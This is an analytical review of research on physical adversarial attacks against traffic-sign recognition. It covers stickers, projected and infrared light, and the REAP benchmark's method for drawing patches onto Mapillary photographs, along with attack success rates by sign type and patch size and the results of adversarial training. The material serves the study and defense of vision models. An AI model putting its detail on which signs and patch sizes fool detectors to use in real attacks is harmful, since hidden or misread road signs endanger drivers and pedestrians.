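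| Projected light, brighter room | LISA-CNN 100%, GTSRB-CNN 48.0% | YOLOv3 96.5%, Mask R-CNN 14.0% |
| Projected light, from a car shortly before sunset | Both 100% | Both over 77% |
| Infrared light, simulated in dim surroundings | GTSRB 95.1%, LISA 98.0% | YOLOv8 100%, Faster R-CNN 100% |
| Infrared light, from a car at 30 km/h | 84.4% | 85.7% |

The choice of network matters at least as much as the cropping. In the brighter room, YOLOv3 missed the sign in full frames about twice as often as GTSRB-CNN misread it in crops, while Mask R-CNN failed much less often than either. In the drive-by test with the projector, the two classifiers did worse than the two detectors. But all these frames show the same stop sign, so we can't tell whether the ranking would hold for other signs.

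The infrared attack was, if anything, easier in full scenes, where it needed an average of only 3 to 5 queries to hide a sign from a detector, compared with about 70 to make a classifier misname a crop. Hiding a sign may be the easier task, because the attacker only has to lower the detector's confidence and doesn't have to make another sign type score higher than the correct one. The test also left out small signs, which removed much of the difficulty that distance adds. YOLOv8 also wasn't very reliable before the attack, with an mAP of 64.9 on clean Mapillary pictures, compared with 90.8 for Faster R-CNN on GTSDB.

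None of these experiments changes only the cropping. Lu and colleagues came closest by giving the same YOLO detector 100 street photographs and 100 crops of the same signs. They attacked both versions digitally in three ways and thought the attacks were stronger on the crops. The results for two of the attacks don't clearly support this. One reduced the detection rate to zero in both versions. Another reduced it from 30% to 6% in full scenes and from 11% to 3% in crops, relative drops of 80% and 73%. Only the simplest attack clearly did better on crops, where the detector found none of the signs, compared with 8% in full scenes. All three attacks could change every pixel, including the background, so the test reveals little about stickers.

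### What if a detector does the cropping?

Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attack on a sign classifier is no particular threat in itself, because there is little need to classify images filled by a single sign except as one step in a larger system. Two-stage systems do include this step, since their classifier names signs that a detector has cropped from the scene. A test on cropped signs is therefore a reasonable model of the second stage if its crops resemble the detector's.

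A detector's crops are less precise than a dataset's. If the box around a sign 40 pixels wide is 10 pixels too far right, it still counts as a hit under the usual rule. After scaling to 32 by 32 pixels, the sign sits 8 pixels too far left, and its left quarter is missing. The 10-inch patch is 9 pixels wide at this scale, so a patch on the left edge of the sign would be almost entirely outside the crop. A patch in the middle would still be in the crop, but 8 pixels left of where the attacker expected it.

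In the random cropping test by Eykholt and colleagues, both classifiers gave the wrong answer the attacker intended less often than they had for hand-cropped photographs, but random cropping did not reliably restore the right answer. The share of wrong answers of any kind fell from 100% to 90% for LISA-CNN and rose from 87% (13 of the 15 hand-cropped photographs) to 100% for GTSRB-CNN.

Some of those errors may be unrelated to the stickers. *SLAP* tested a defense that randomly resizes and pads each crop to try to disrupt the attack. In the brightest room, the defense raised the share of frames in which the classifier failed to recognize the stop sign from 13% to 51% for GTSRB-CNN and from 69% to 96% for LISA-CNN. The paper concludes that neither network saw enough variation during training. A classifier with this weakness would also make more mistakes on a detector's crops when there is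 no attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues did test a complete two-stage system. A program searched each video frame for circles, cropped them, and passed them to a GTSRB classifier. In drive-by tests, more than 90% of their targeted attacks succeeded, so automatic cropping alone doesn't stop an attack. However, the program looked only for circular edges, which the altered signs still had. A neural detector might react to the pattern itself. The first stage also causes errors of its own: the classifier got 98.5% of GTSRB crops right, while the whole system reached an mAP of 77.1 on the street scenes of GTSDB. (The two measures differ, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the detector is to blame.)

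No published experiment seems to have tested the same attacked signs both with a modern detector and classifier and with the classifier alone on hand-drawn crops. Testing on hand-drawn crops could underestimate or overestimate how often the whole system fails. Suppose a patch makes the classifier misname 50% of the signs in these crops. If the patch also hides 20% of signs from the detector, and the classifier still misnames half of the rest, the whole system fails on 60%. If the detector still misses 20% but its looser crops reduce the misnaming to 30%, the system fails on 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%.

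## How was a realistic attack benchmark built from Mapillary images?

Testing a patch on a detector requires many street photographs of signs that carry the patch. Researchers can't put stickers on thousands of road signs around the world, so Hingun and colleagues designed REAP to draw any patch onto the signs in existing Mapillary photographs. REAP adjusts the patch to the size, tilt and lighting of each sign. Earlier tests had done this for very few signs or not at all.

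### Real stickers, pasted patches and simulators

Physical tests are the most realistic, but they are still very small. In 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues stuck two printed bars on a "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m. Four networks classified the photographs and got 6 of the 16 answers right after ordinary training and 12 after training with the new defense. The improvement of 37.5 percentage points therefore depends on four photographs of one sign. Hingun and colleagues point out that such tests are also hard to compare, because every group chooses its own distances, angles, lighting and printer.

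The largest earlier collection of photographed patches was *APRICOT*, from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches, each 10 inches wide, and 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them in public places with their phones. Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as a cat or a suitcase. The patches aren't meant to hide objects, and they aren't designed for road signs.

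Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended false report in 50% of tests when the researchers pasted them into photographs by computer, but in only 17% of the photographs of printed patches. Much of this drop may be due to size, because the pasted patches took up 5% to 25% of the image and the printed ones usually about 2%. Among patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the printed ones worked more often (15% against 7%). The drop from 50% to 17% therefore doesn't measure how much printing and photographing a patch weakens the attack.

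APRICOT is useful for testing whether a defense detects a patch, but the patches in its photographs are fixed. To test a new patch, a researcher would have to print it and send volunteers out again to take photographs.

A simulated patch is much easier to replace. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) randomly rotated and shifted ready-made patches and pasted them onto photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. It tested 127 models on the results. These patches don't follow the tilt of any object or the light in the scene. In a driving simulator such as CARLA, the light and the angle are consistent, and a researcher can put the camera anywhere. But researchers have to build every scene by hand, and the result still looks artificial.

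Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, found a compromise for stop signs. They collected photographs of stop signs from the web and replaced each sign with a drawn one that carried their stickers. To tilt the drawn sign correctly, they estimated the angle of the original from its box as

angle = arccos(width / height)

because a stop sign is as wide as it is high and looks narrower when it is turned away. A box 30 pixels wide and 40 pixels high gives an angle of about 41 degrees. They also put drawn signs next to roads in photographs that had no stop sign. These pictures served to compute the stickers, which the researchers then printed and tested by filming a real stop sign with two phones.

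Hingun and colleagues consider this one of the two closest predecessors of REAP (the other is APRICOT), but they object that the signs are drawn and that the lighting doesn't match the scene. Zhao and colleagues did make the drawn signs lighter or darker, but at random.

### Finding out what the signs are

REAP needs the outline of each sign to place the patch, and the sign type to estimate the sign's real size and check the detector's output. Vistas has only the outlines, and MTSD has only the types.

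Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier on sign crops from MTSD and used it to label the signs in Vistas by type. It classified about 98% of the MTSD validation crops correctly. At that rate, almost 300 signs in the finished benchmark would have been mislabeled, and accuracy could be lower on photographs from another dataset. So a program compared each predicted type with the shape of the sign's outline and flagged the mismatches, and the researchers inspected the labels that the program couldn't verify.

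The shape check can catch a stop sign that the classifier labeled as a round sign, but a person has to notice mistakes between signs of the same shape, such as a 50 km/h limit labeled as 60 km/h.

The result was 14,651 signs in 8,433 images, about 8% of the traffic signs in Vistas. Many signs in Vistas show only their backs, and the researchers also left out types without a standard size, such as most direction signs.

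The remaining signs seem somewhat easier to recognize than those in MTSD. In the 2022 version of the study, Hingun and colleagues trained two detectors on MTSD and tested them without patches. Faster R-CNN missed or misnamed an average of 29.9% of the signs in the MTSD test images, compared with 16.2% in the benchmark. For YOLOv5, the figures were 17.2% and 14.2%.

### From an outline to a tilted patch

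To draw a patch at the right angle, the program needs to know where four points of the undistorted sign appear in the photograph. It finds these keypoints in four steps:

1. Trace the edge of the sign's outline.
2. Take the convex hull, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the outline. This closes any dents left by a careless annotator or by a twig in front of the sign.
3. Fit an ellipse to the hull. If the fit is poor, the sign isn't round, so fit a polygon instead.
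4. Check that the shape agrees with the type predicted by the classifier.

For a polygon, the keypoints are four of its corners. For a round sign, the program uses the four endpoints of the ellipse's long and short axes. The researchers then checked all the annotations and corrected the errors they found.

A point (*x*, *y*) on the flat drawing of the sign moves to this position in the photograph:

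x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

This is a perspective transform with eight unknowns, *a* to *h*. Each keypoint provides two equations, one for each coordinate, so four keypoints are exactly enough to solve for the unknowns.

A triangle has only three corners, which give six equations, so for triangular signs the researchers set *g* and *h* to zero, leaving six unknowns. The result is an affine transform, which can stretch and slant the patch but can't make the far side smaller than the near side.

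The difference hardly matters for a distant sign. If a 90 cm wide sign is turned by 30 degrees, one edge is 45 cm closer to the camera than the other. From 20 meters away, the near edge looks about 2% taller, which is less than a pixel on a sign 40 pixels high. Triangles also make up only a tenth of the signs, while more than half are round.

### How big is a ten-inch patch?

A photograph doesn't show how large a sign really is. Hingun and colleagues therefore sorted the signs into 11 groups by shape and size and gave each group one standard size, based on the US guideline for expressways. This lets them specify a patch's size in inches, which they prefer to a fixed percentage of the sign because real signs differ so much in size.

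The table shows five of the groups. The last column is the share of the sign that a 10-by-10-inch patch would cover, calculated from the assumed dimensions.

| Group | Assumed width × height | Signs in the 2022 version | Share covered by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon | 915 × 915 mm | 637 | 9% |
| Upside-down triangle | 1,220 × 1,072 mm | 824 | 10% |
| Circle | 750 × 750 mm | 7,971 | 15% |
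| Square | 600 × 600 mm | 1,075 | 18% |
| Small rectangle | 458 × 610 mm | 715 | 23% |

The same patch covers more than twice as much of a small rectangular sign as of a stop sign. This may explain some of the differences in attack success between the groups.

The assumed size can also be wrong. American stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, depending on the road, but the benchmark treats them all as 36 inches wide. A patch drawn as 10 inches therefore corresponds to a real patch of 6.7 inches on a 24-inch sign and 13.3 inches on a 48-inch sign. The photographs also come from all over the world, and other countries have their own standard sizes.

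### Matching the light

A sign in a photograph rarely spans the full range from black (0) to white (1), as a digital patch can. In shade or haze, the sign's white parts may look gray and its black parts may not be fully dark. A patch pasted on at full contrast would stand out from the sign more than any real sticker could.

Hingun and colleagues correct this by changing every value *P* in the patch to

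P′ = αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. They take both from the sign in the photograph. β is the 20th percentile of its pixel values, that is, the value that 20% of them lie below. α is the difference between the 80th and the 20th percentile.

Suppose these percentiles are 0.7 and 0.2. Then α is 0.5 and β is 0.2. Black in the patch becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, and white becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The contrast between black and white drops from 1 to 0.5. This weakens the attack, because the detector reacts to differences between neighboring pixels, and all of them are halved.

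The researchers use percentiles instead of the darkest and brightest pixels because a single glaring spot could otherwise set the contrast for the whole patch. They also pool the red, green and blue values, since adjusting each color separately would let the mostly red surface of a stop sign tint the patch red. The drawback is that the patch doesn't take on the color of the light, such as the orange of a sunset.

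The percentile rule can fail on signs that are mostly one color. Suppose a white sign in the same dim light has black text on 15% of its surface, with a value of 0.2 for the text and 0.7 for the rest. Because only 15% of the values are dark, the 20th and 80th percentiles are both 0.7, so α is zero and the patch becomes a blank, light gray square. In a real photograph, blurred letters and noise would leave some contrast, but the rule may still make attacks on mostly white signs look weaker than they are. The 2022 version used the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would have given the correct α of 0.5 here.

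### Drawing the patch into the photograph

The program first relights the patch and then tilts and scales it to fit the sign. To combine it with the photograph, the program uses a mask *M*, a second picture that is 1 where the patch is and 0 everywhere else. Hingun and colleagues give the final image as

X′ = t_g(M) ⊙ t_g(t_l(P)) + (1 − t_g(M)) ⊙ X

Here *X* is the original photograph, *t_l* is the relighting, *t_g* is the tilting and scaling, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The new image shows the patch where the transformed mask is 1 and the original photograph where it is 0.

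At the edge of the patch, the mask has values between 0 and 1 because tilting and scaling average neighboring pixels. This makes the patch blend into the sign instead of ending in a jagged line. For example, if the mask is 0.25 at a pixel where the patch is 0.6 and the sign is 0.3, the result is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.375.

All these steps are differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to any pixel of the patch would change the final image. With α at 0.5, for instance, making a patch pixel brighter by 0.1 makes the corresponding part of the image brighter by 0.05, before any averaging with neighboring pixels. The program can then calculate how the change in the image would affect the detector's confidence in the sign.

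An attacker can therefore compute a patch directly on realistic images with the correction method that Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker. Without differentiable steps, the attacker would have to try many patches and keep the ones that worked, and these would probably be weaker. A defender benefits too, because adversarial training keeps requiring new patches as the detector learns.

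The process is also fast enough for routine use. Hingun and colleagues ran the whole 2022 benchmark in about five hours on one graphics processor.

### Comparing drawn patches with real ones

To find out how realistic the drawn patches are, Hingun and colleagues took 11 real signs, one from each group, to four places with different lighting. They photographed each sign with and without a printed patch, which gave them 44 pairs of photos. For each pair, they then drew the same patch onto the photo without one and compared the result with the photo of the printed patch.

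They measured how far the corners of the drawn patch were from those of the real one, and how much the pixel values differed on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are root-mean-square errors, which give large errors extra weight. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the 44 pairs.

| What the researchers compared | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the corners | Shift and scale only | 1.72 ± 1.19 |
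| | Affine transform | 1.35 ± 0.49 |
| | Perspective transform | 1.13 ± 0.41 |
| Pixel values | Percentile rule | 0.110 ± 0.034 |
| | Fitted polynomial | 0.113 ± 0.037 |
| | Color transfer | 0.117 ± 0.035 |

The perspective transform placed the corners most accurately, with an error of a little more than one unit (presumably pixels). But this error was measured on signs whose keypoints the researchers had marked by hand. The benchmark takes its keypoints from the Vistas outlines, so its patches may be placed less accurately.

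The three relighting methods in the table performed almost equally well. The last two match the colors of one picture to another in more complicated ways, so simplicity is a reason to use the percentile rule, but the test doesn't show that it is clearly more accurate. The researchers chose the 20th percentile because it gave the smallest error on these same 44 pairs, so the error on new signs is probably a little larger.

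An error of 0.110 isn't negligible either. On the dim sign in the example above, black and white are only 0.5 apart, so the error would be more than a fifth of the patch's contrast. Part of the error may come from the printer and the camera, because the comparison was with photographs of printed patches. The 44 pairs show only 11 physical signs.

### What the simulation leaves out

REAP doesn't simulate printing. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary color printers reproduce strongly saturated colors poorly, so they limited the saturation of their stickers. An attack computed on REAP can use any color a screen can display, including some that would print differently, which probably makes the simulated patch stronger than a real one.

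The relighting formula adjusts the whole sign uniformly. If a tree's shadow covers the left half of the sign, a real patch in the middle would be half in shadow, but the simulated patch is lit evenly. The formula also can't produce a bright reflection on one part of a glossy sticker.

Two simplifications in the program tend to help the attacker. First, it doesn't add motion blur or camera noise to the patch, so the patch would be too sharp on a sign blurred by the car's movement. It does shrink the patch along with the sign, so a patch on a distant sign loses its fine detail. Second, the published formula has no term for objects in front of the sign, so the program would apparently draw the patch over a branch that should hide part of it.

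Each photograph also captures a single moment, so REAP can measure how many different signs a patch works on, but not whether the patch would keep working throughout a car's approach.

### Two benchmarks called REAP

Hingun and colleagues first presented REAP in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. That version had only the 11 groups based on shape and size. In August 2023, they added a version with detailed sign types, named it REAP, and renamed the older one REAP-S. Results "on REAP" from before August 2023 are therefore results on REAP-S.

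The new REAP has 100 sign types. Hingun and colleagues kept only the most common types because most MTSD types had fewer than ten signs in Vistas, and they needed some signs of each type to compute a patch and others to test it. The often-quoted total of 14,651 signs dates from 2022, so it describes REAP-S, although the counts for the 11 groups add up to 14,648. The version with 100 types has slightly fewer signs.

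The two versions also count errors differently. If a patch makes a detector mistake a 50 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign, the attack succeeds on REAP but fails on REAP-S, because the detector still correctly classifies the sign as round. An attacker on REAP-S also has to find one patch that works on all round signs, from speed limits to parking bans, rather than on just one type. Hingun and colleagues therefore call REAP-S the more "defender-friendly" of the two.

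Even results for the same 11 groups differ between the two editions of the study. With a 10-by-10-inch patch against Faster R-CNN, the average attack success rate was 24.7% in 2022 (under the name REAP) and 39.2% in 2023 (under the name REAP-S). Between editions, Hingun and colleagues changed the attack method, the relighting percentiles and how they set the detector's confidence threshold, so the increase doesn't mean that the newer detector was easier to fool.

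## How well do attacks work on the realistic benchmark, and do simpler tests predict it?

Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors they had trained on MTSD photographs: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF (a one-stage relative of YOLO) and DINO, a newer transformer-based design that can relate distant parts of a picture to each other. The attacker had full access to the detector and computed one patch for each sign type, using 5 photographs on REAP and 50 on REAP-S. The attacks used a 10 by 10 inch patch, a 10 by 20 inch patch, or two 10 by 20 inch patches.

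The table shows the false negative rate on REAP, averaged over its 100 sign types.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10×10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10×20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The small patch raises the FNR by 11 to 18 percentage points, and the largest raises it to between 50% and 73%. The study doesn't report attack success rates for REAP, but the FNRs imply rates of roughly 12% to 21% for the small patch and 48% to 67% for the largest, or slightly more if the patches made the detector find some signs it had otherwise missed.

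On REAP-S, with its 11 groups of signs, the small patch raises the FNR by 23 to 32 points. (The text of the study puts this rise at 8 to 12 points, which contradicts its own table. The table is more likely to be right, because its FNRs fit the attack success rates printed next to them.)

The small patch does more damage on REAP-S, the version that Hingun and colleagues call "defender-friendly", than on REAP. They don't explain this. The attacker had ten times as many photographs to work with on REAP-S, which may have helped, and the two averages cover different mixtures of signs. Faster R-CNN also misses 20.2% of clean signs on REAP-S but only 4.3% on REAP, even though it has to tell far more types apart on REAP. REAP leaves out signs that the labeling program couldn't confidently assign to a type, and those may have been the hardest to recognize.

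### The same attack on drawn signs

The study also ran the attack in a synthetic test of the kind that earlier researchers had used. There is one drawn sign for each of the 11 groups. A program turns it by up to 15 degrees and pastes it at a random place onto a street photograph. The attacker computes the patch with 50 backgrounds, and the test uses 2,000 others for each group. Hingun and colleagues set the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about as many clean signs in this test as on REAP-S. These are the average attack success rates:

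| Patch | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 inches | Drawn | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| | REAP-S | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10×20 inches | Drawn | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| | REAP-S | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | Drawn | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| | REAP-S | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

Attacks with the small patch succeed about twice as often on drawn signs as on photographed ones. The difference shrinks for the largest patch, partly because success rates on drawn signs are already near 100% and can't rise much further.

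The drawn signs are also misleading about how the detectors compare. They make YOLOF look much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, but on photographs the two are equally vulnerable to the small patch.

Worse patches for REAP-S are unlikely to explain the gap between the tests, even though each test supplied its own pictures for computing them. Hingun and colleagues tried patches computed on drawn signs against adversarially trained detectors. These patches fooled Faster R-CNN on 43.9% of drawn signs, but patches computed in the same way fooled it on only 2.7% of photographed signs. The rate fell from 73.4% to 12.2% for YOLOF and from 22.6% to 0.4% for DINO. For these detectors at least, most of the gap must therefore come from the test pictures and from how the program draws the patch into them.

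Drawn signs are easier to attack because they vary less. The drawn circle is always the same clean, evenly lit sign facing the camera, so a patch for it has to work on only one picture, placed on many backgrounds. A patch for the circles in REAP-S has to work on thousands of different signs, each with its own tilt and lighting.

The results on drawn signs also depend on how the researcher sets up the test. Changing only the range of rotation shifted the success rate by as much as 20 to 40 points for many signs. REAP-S has no such setting, because each photograph determines how its sign is rotated.

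### Do the two tests at least rank the signs alike?

The synthetic test exaggerates every success rate, and Hingun and colleagues conclude that it also fails to show which signs are most at risk. They find "no clear relationship" between its success rates and those on the realistic benchmark. This table shows both rates for Faster R-CNN and the small patch, along with the share of each sign that the patch covers according to the assumed dimensions.

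| Group | Signs in REAP-S | Share covered | Success on drawn signs | Success on REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 317 | 18% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| Square | 1,075 | 18% | 100.0% | 80.1% |
| Triangle | 636 | 18% | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Small rectangle | 715 | 23% | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| Medium rectangle | 544 | 9% | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| Octagon | 637 | 9% | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Circle | 7,971 | 15% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
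| Pentagon | 133 | 10% | about 39% | 26.0% |
| Large rectangle | 361 | 6% | 84.8% | 10.2% |
| Large diamond | 1,435 | 8% | 17.0% | 6.1% |
| Upside-down triangle | 824 | 10% | 16.4% | 3.8% |

The two rankings have more in common than the study suggests. The same four groups are at the top of both, and large diamonds and upside-down triangles are at the bottom of both. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, works out at about 0.87 for these figures and 0.85 for YOLOF. (This calculation is not in the study. The study also plots the rates for DINO, but has no table of DINO's rates on drawn signs to check.)

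The synthetic test is of little use for distinguishing between the signs it rates as vulnerable. Six groups of signs have attack success rates between 97.5% and 100% when drawn, but their rates in photographs range from 26% to 89%. Octagons and small diamonds, for example, are about equally easy to attack when drawn but not in photographs. Some rankings also reverse, as with large rectangles, which are far more vulnerable than medium ones when drawn and far less vulnerable in photographs.

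On photographs, the attack's success seems to depend heavily on how much of the sign the patch covers. The attack succeeds on 62% to 89% of signs in the four groups where the patch covers at least 18% of the sign, and on at most 34% in the other seven. This pattern hardly appears on the drawn signs, where even a patch that covers 9% of the octagon almost always works.

The scoring may explain part of the high success rate for small diamonds. REAP-S treats small and large diamonds as different types, so an attack counts as a success if the detector still finds a small diamond but puts it in the wrong size group. The study doesn't report how many successes were of this kind.

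### How much of the gap is lighting?

To find out which step of the simulation matters most, Hingun and colleagues simplified one step at a time and measured the detectors' mAP under attack, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

| How the program draws the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective transform and relighting (standard) | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Affine transform instead of perspective | 51.1 | 47.2 |
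| Only shifting and scaling | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| Perspective transform, no relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Ignoring the sign's tilt lowers the detectors' scores by at most about 3 points. Leaving out relighting lowers them by 14 and 17 points, and raises the attack success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

The small patch's success rate on drawn signs is 34 points higher than on REAP-S for Faster R-CNN and 50 points higher for YOLOF. Lighting could therefore account for somewhat less than half of the gap. This estimate is rough because the effects of lighting, tilt and real signs may not be additive. But relighting the patches while keeping the drawn signs would probably still give success rates that are too high.

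Because lighting has such a large effect, the accuracy of the relighting rule also matters. The standard rule uses the 20th and 80th percentiles of the sign's pixel values. Using the 10th and 90th instead lowers the mAP under attack to 48.1 for Faster R-CNN and 44.3 for YOLOF, a bigger change than ignoring the tilt causes. Using the 30th and 70th raises YOLOF's mAP to 50.4. The choice of the 20th percentile is based on photographs of only 11 signs, so the success rates on REAP could easily be a few points too high or too low.

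Other researchers have also found lighting hard to imitate. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) measured a detector's mAP at different brightness levels with patches in two positions. A simple digital imitation of the patches gave similar results in cases where the results of the real experiments differed.

### What if every sign counts equally?

The average of 39.2% for Faster R-CNN is a macro-average, so the 133 pentagons count as much as the 7,971 circles. The published percentages for pentagons all fit a total of 73 signs, presumably those left after the study set aside photographs for the attacker and dropped signs that the detector missed even without an attack. The result for these few signs ranged from 15% to 42%, depending on the method of attack.

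Circles make up 54% of the signs in REAP-S, and the attack succeeds on only about a quarter of them. Weighting each group's success rate by its number of signs lowers the average from 39.2% to about 32% for Faster R-CNN, from 38.9% to about 30% for YOLOF, and from 28.0% to about 26% for DINO. These weighted averages don't come from the study. They are approximate because they count all signs in each group, not just those in the test that the detector recognized without a patch.

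The same weighting raises Faster R-CNN's average on drawn signs from 73% to about 84%, because the drawn circle is so easy to attack. The gap between the two tests grows from 34 points to 52. Whether the macro-average or the weighted average is the better summary depends on the question, but the synthetic test is a worse predictor when signs are weighted by how often they appear in Mapillary's photographs.

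### Are patches a smaller threat than people believed?

Hingun and colleagues write in their conclusion that clearly visible patches fool an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs. That figure matches only the result for DINO, the most resistant of the three detectors, with the smallest patch on REAP-S. The same patch fools Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on 39% of signs. The medium patch fools those two on more than half, and the largest fools all three on 82% to 86%.

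REAP argues that the largest patch is too conspicuous to be a practical threat. It also notes that Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used stickers of about this size, which would explain why those attacks worked so well. REAP is therefore consistent with the earlier physical tests, but suggests that their success depended on covering much of the sign.

The argument about visibility is weaker. People may notice a pair of large stickers on a stop sign, but the stickers can still affect the next car unless someone removes them first. Stickers can also look like ordinary vandalism, which is why Eykholt and colleagues made some of theirs look like graffiti.

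The two large patches together cover about 37% of an octagon, 58% of a circle and 92% of a small rectangle. Some of these signs would be hard to recognize even if the patches were blank. The study doesn't report a test with blank patches of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the 82% to 86% is due to the computed pattern.

The small-patch results may underestimate what an attacker could do. Hingun and colleagues used only five or fifty photographs to compute a patch, while an attacker could collect thousands, and they acknowledge that more might help. They kept the number low so that enough signs remained for the test. They tried to compensate by randomly changing the colors or adding noise while computing the patch, but this made almost no difference, and Faster R-CNN's FNR on REAP stayed between 15.4% and 16.1%.

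The main results use DPatch, which tries to increase all of the detector's errors at once, including badly placed boxes. Against YOLOF on REAP-S, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues combined with a different optimizer (the procedure that decides how to correct the patch at each step) was stronger, with an average success rate of 48.0% compared with 38.9% for the attack in the main results. About 40% of that difference comes from the pentagons, but the rate for octagons also rose from 18.6% to 27.5%. Against DINO, none of the four combinations of attack and optimizer worked on more than 2.3% of octagons.

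Other simplifications help the attacker. The attack has full access to the detector, and nobody has to print the patch. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90. Printing had changed the color of almost every pixel. A patch that barely hides a sign on REAP might not work once printed.

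On the benchmark, a single 10-inch patch computed from a few photographs usually fails on large signs but often works on small ones. Larger patches work on most signs unless the detector has a defense. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the benchmark paper's conclusion.

### Adversarial training

Hingun and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defense. For each sign in a training picture, they computed a new patch in five correction steps and put it at a random location, so that the detector wouldn't learn to handle patches in only one place. To save time, they started from the patches of the previous pass through the data. The table shows how often per-class patches succeeded on REAP-S after this training.

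| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 inches | 5.1% | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| 10×20 inches | 23.5% | 34.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 53.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% |

The defense works well against the small patch on all three detectors, but the largest patch still hides more than half of the signs from Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. The study's conclusion mentions a drop of about 5 points in mAP on clean images, but in the table for REAP, clean mAP is practically unchanged for Faster R-CNN and YOLOF and rises from 68.2 to 74.2 for DINO.

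The attack clearly didn't work as intended against the adversarially trained DINO, which detected signs better with patches than without them. On REAP, the detector missed 9.4% of clean signs, but only 1.8% of those with a small patch and 1.2% with a medium one. Its mAP also rose, from 74.2 without a patch to 80.6 with the small one.

Hingun and colleagues suspect that DINO overfitted to certain patches by learning their patterns in training. If patches appeared only on signs during training, DINO might have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. The pattern might even reveal the type of sign, because a patch computed for stop signs looks different from one computed for speed limits. They didn't test this, but it could be tested by sticking the patches on walls and parked cars and checking whether DINO detects signs there.

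If this explanation is right, an attacker might succeed with a patch that doesn't resemble the ones used in training. The study includes several attempts to find such a weakness.

The first test used patches computed for other detectors or on drawn signs. If the defense had merely disrupted the calculation of new patches, these should have worked better. They fooled the adversarially trained DINO on at most 0.4% of signs.

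Per-instance patches, each made for one photograph, raised the success rate to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, to 28.2% on YOLOF (from 17.7% for the best per-class attack) and to 2.7% on DINO. Hingun and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit for any attack with a patch of this size. But they gave each patch only 100 rounds of correction instead of the usual 1,000, because even that took about a week on one graphics processor, so a longer attack might have succeeded more often. They suggest that detectors may be more robust than researchers expect, or that the known attacks may be far from the best possible.

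The last attempt used a patch of 50 by 50 inches, which covers the whole face of every sign. It fooled the ordinary DINO on 99.8% of signs and the other four detectors on more than 99%, but it fooled the adversarially trained DINO on only 66% of all signs and 2% of small diamonds. A detector can still recognize a covered sign on REAP-S because the groups differ mainly in shape, and the outline is still visible. But DINO often confused groups that have the same shape and differ only in size.

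On REAP, where shape alone isn't enough to tell the 100 types apart, the full-size patch succeeded on 78% of signs. That is much worse for a defender than 66%, but the patch's 22% failure rate is also surprising, because a detector that assigned the same type to every sign in each of the 11 shape-and-size groups would get at most 11 of the 100 types right. Either DINO used clues from the surroundings, such as the style of the street, or the patches themselves revealed some of the types.

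Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the adversarially trained detectors really are robust, but say more research is needed to be fully confident. Later work gives some reason for doubt. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defense, can get past many existing defenses. *PBCAT* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly explored adversarial training of detectors against physical attacks, and that early attempts covered only patches.

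### Have stronger attacks or newer detectors changed the picture?

No study since 2023 appears to have reported new attack results on REAP or REAP-S, so it is unclear how a current detector would do on them. Researchers have tested newer attacks on other images. For example, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained its attack against YOLOv5, using stop signs from COCO (a general photo dataset) and speed limit signs from TT100K (a Chinese traffic sign dataset). Its success rates can't be compared with those on REAP.

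The infrared pattern of Zimmer and colleagues comes closest to a stronger attack on the same kind of photographs. It hid nearly all signs from a YOLOv8 detector trained on Mapillary pictures. The attacked pictures also worked every time on a Faster R-CNN detector trained on German street scenes, although the attack had not been computed for that detector. On REAP-S, patches rarely transferred this well between detectors. Those computed for the ordinary Faster R-CNN fooled the adversarially trained YOLOF on 13.5% of signs.

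This shows that realistic street scenes don't protect detectors from every attack. But the infrared attack works best in dim surroundings and adapts to each picture, and its test left out the smallest signs. A per-class patch on REAP has none of these advantages, so the near-perfect results for infrared light and the much lower rates for a small patch can both be right.

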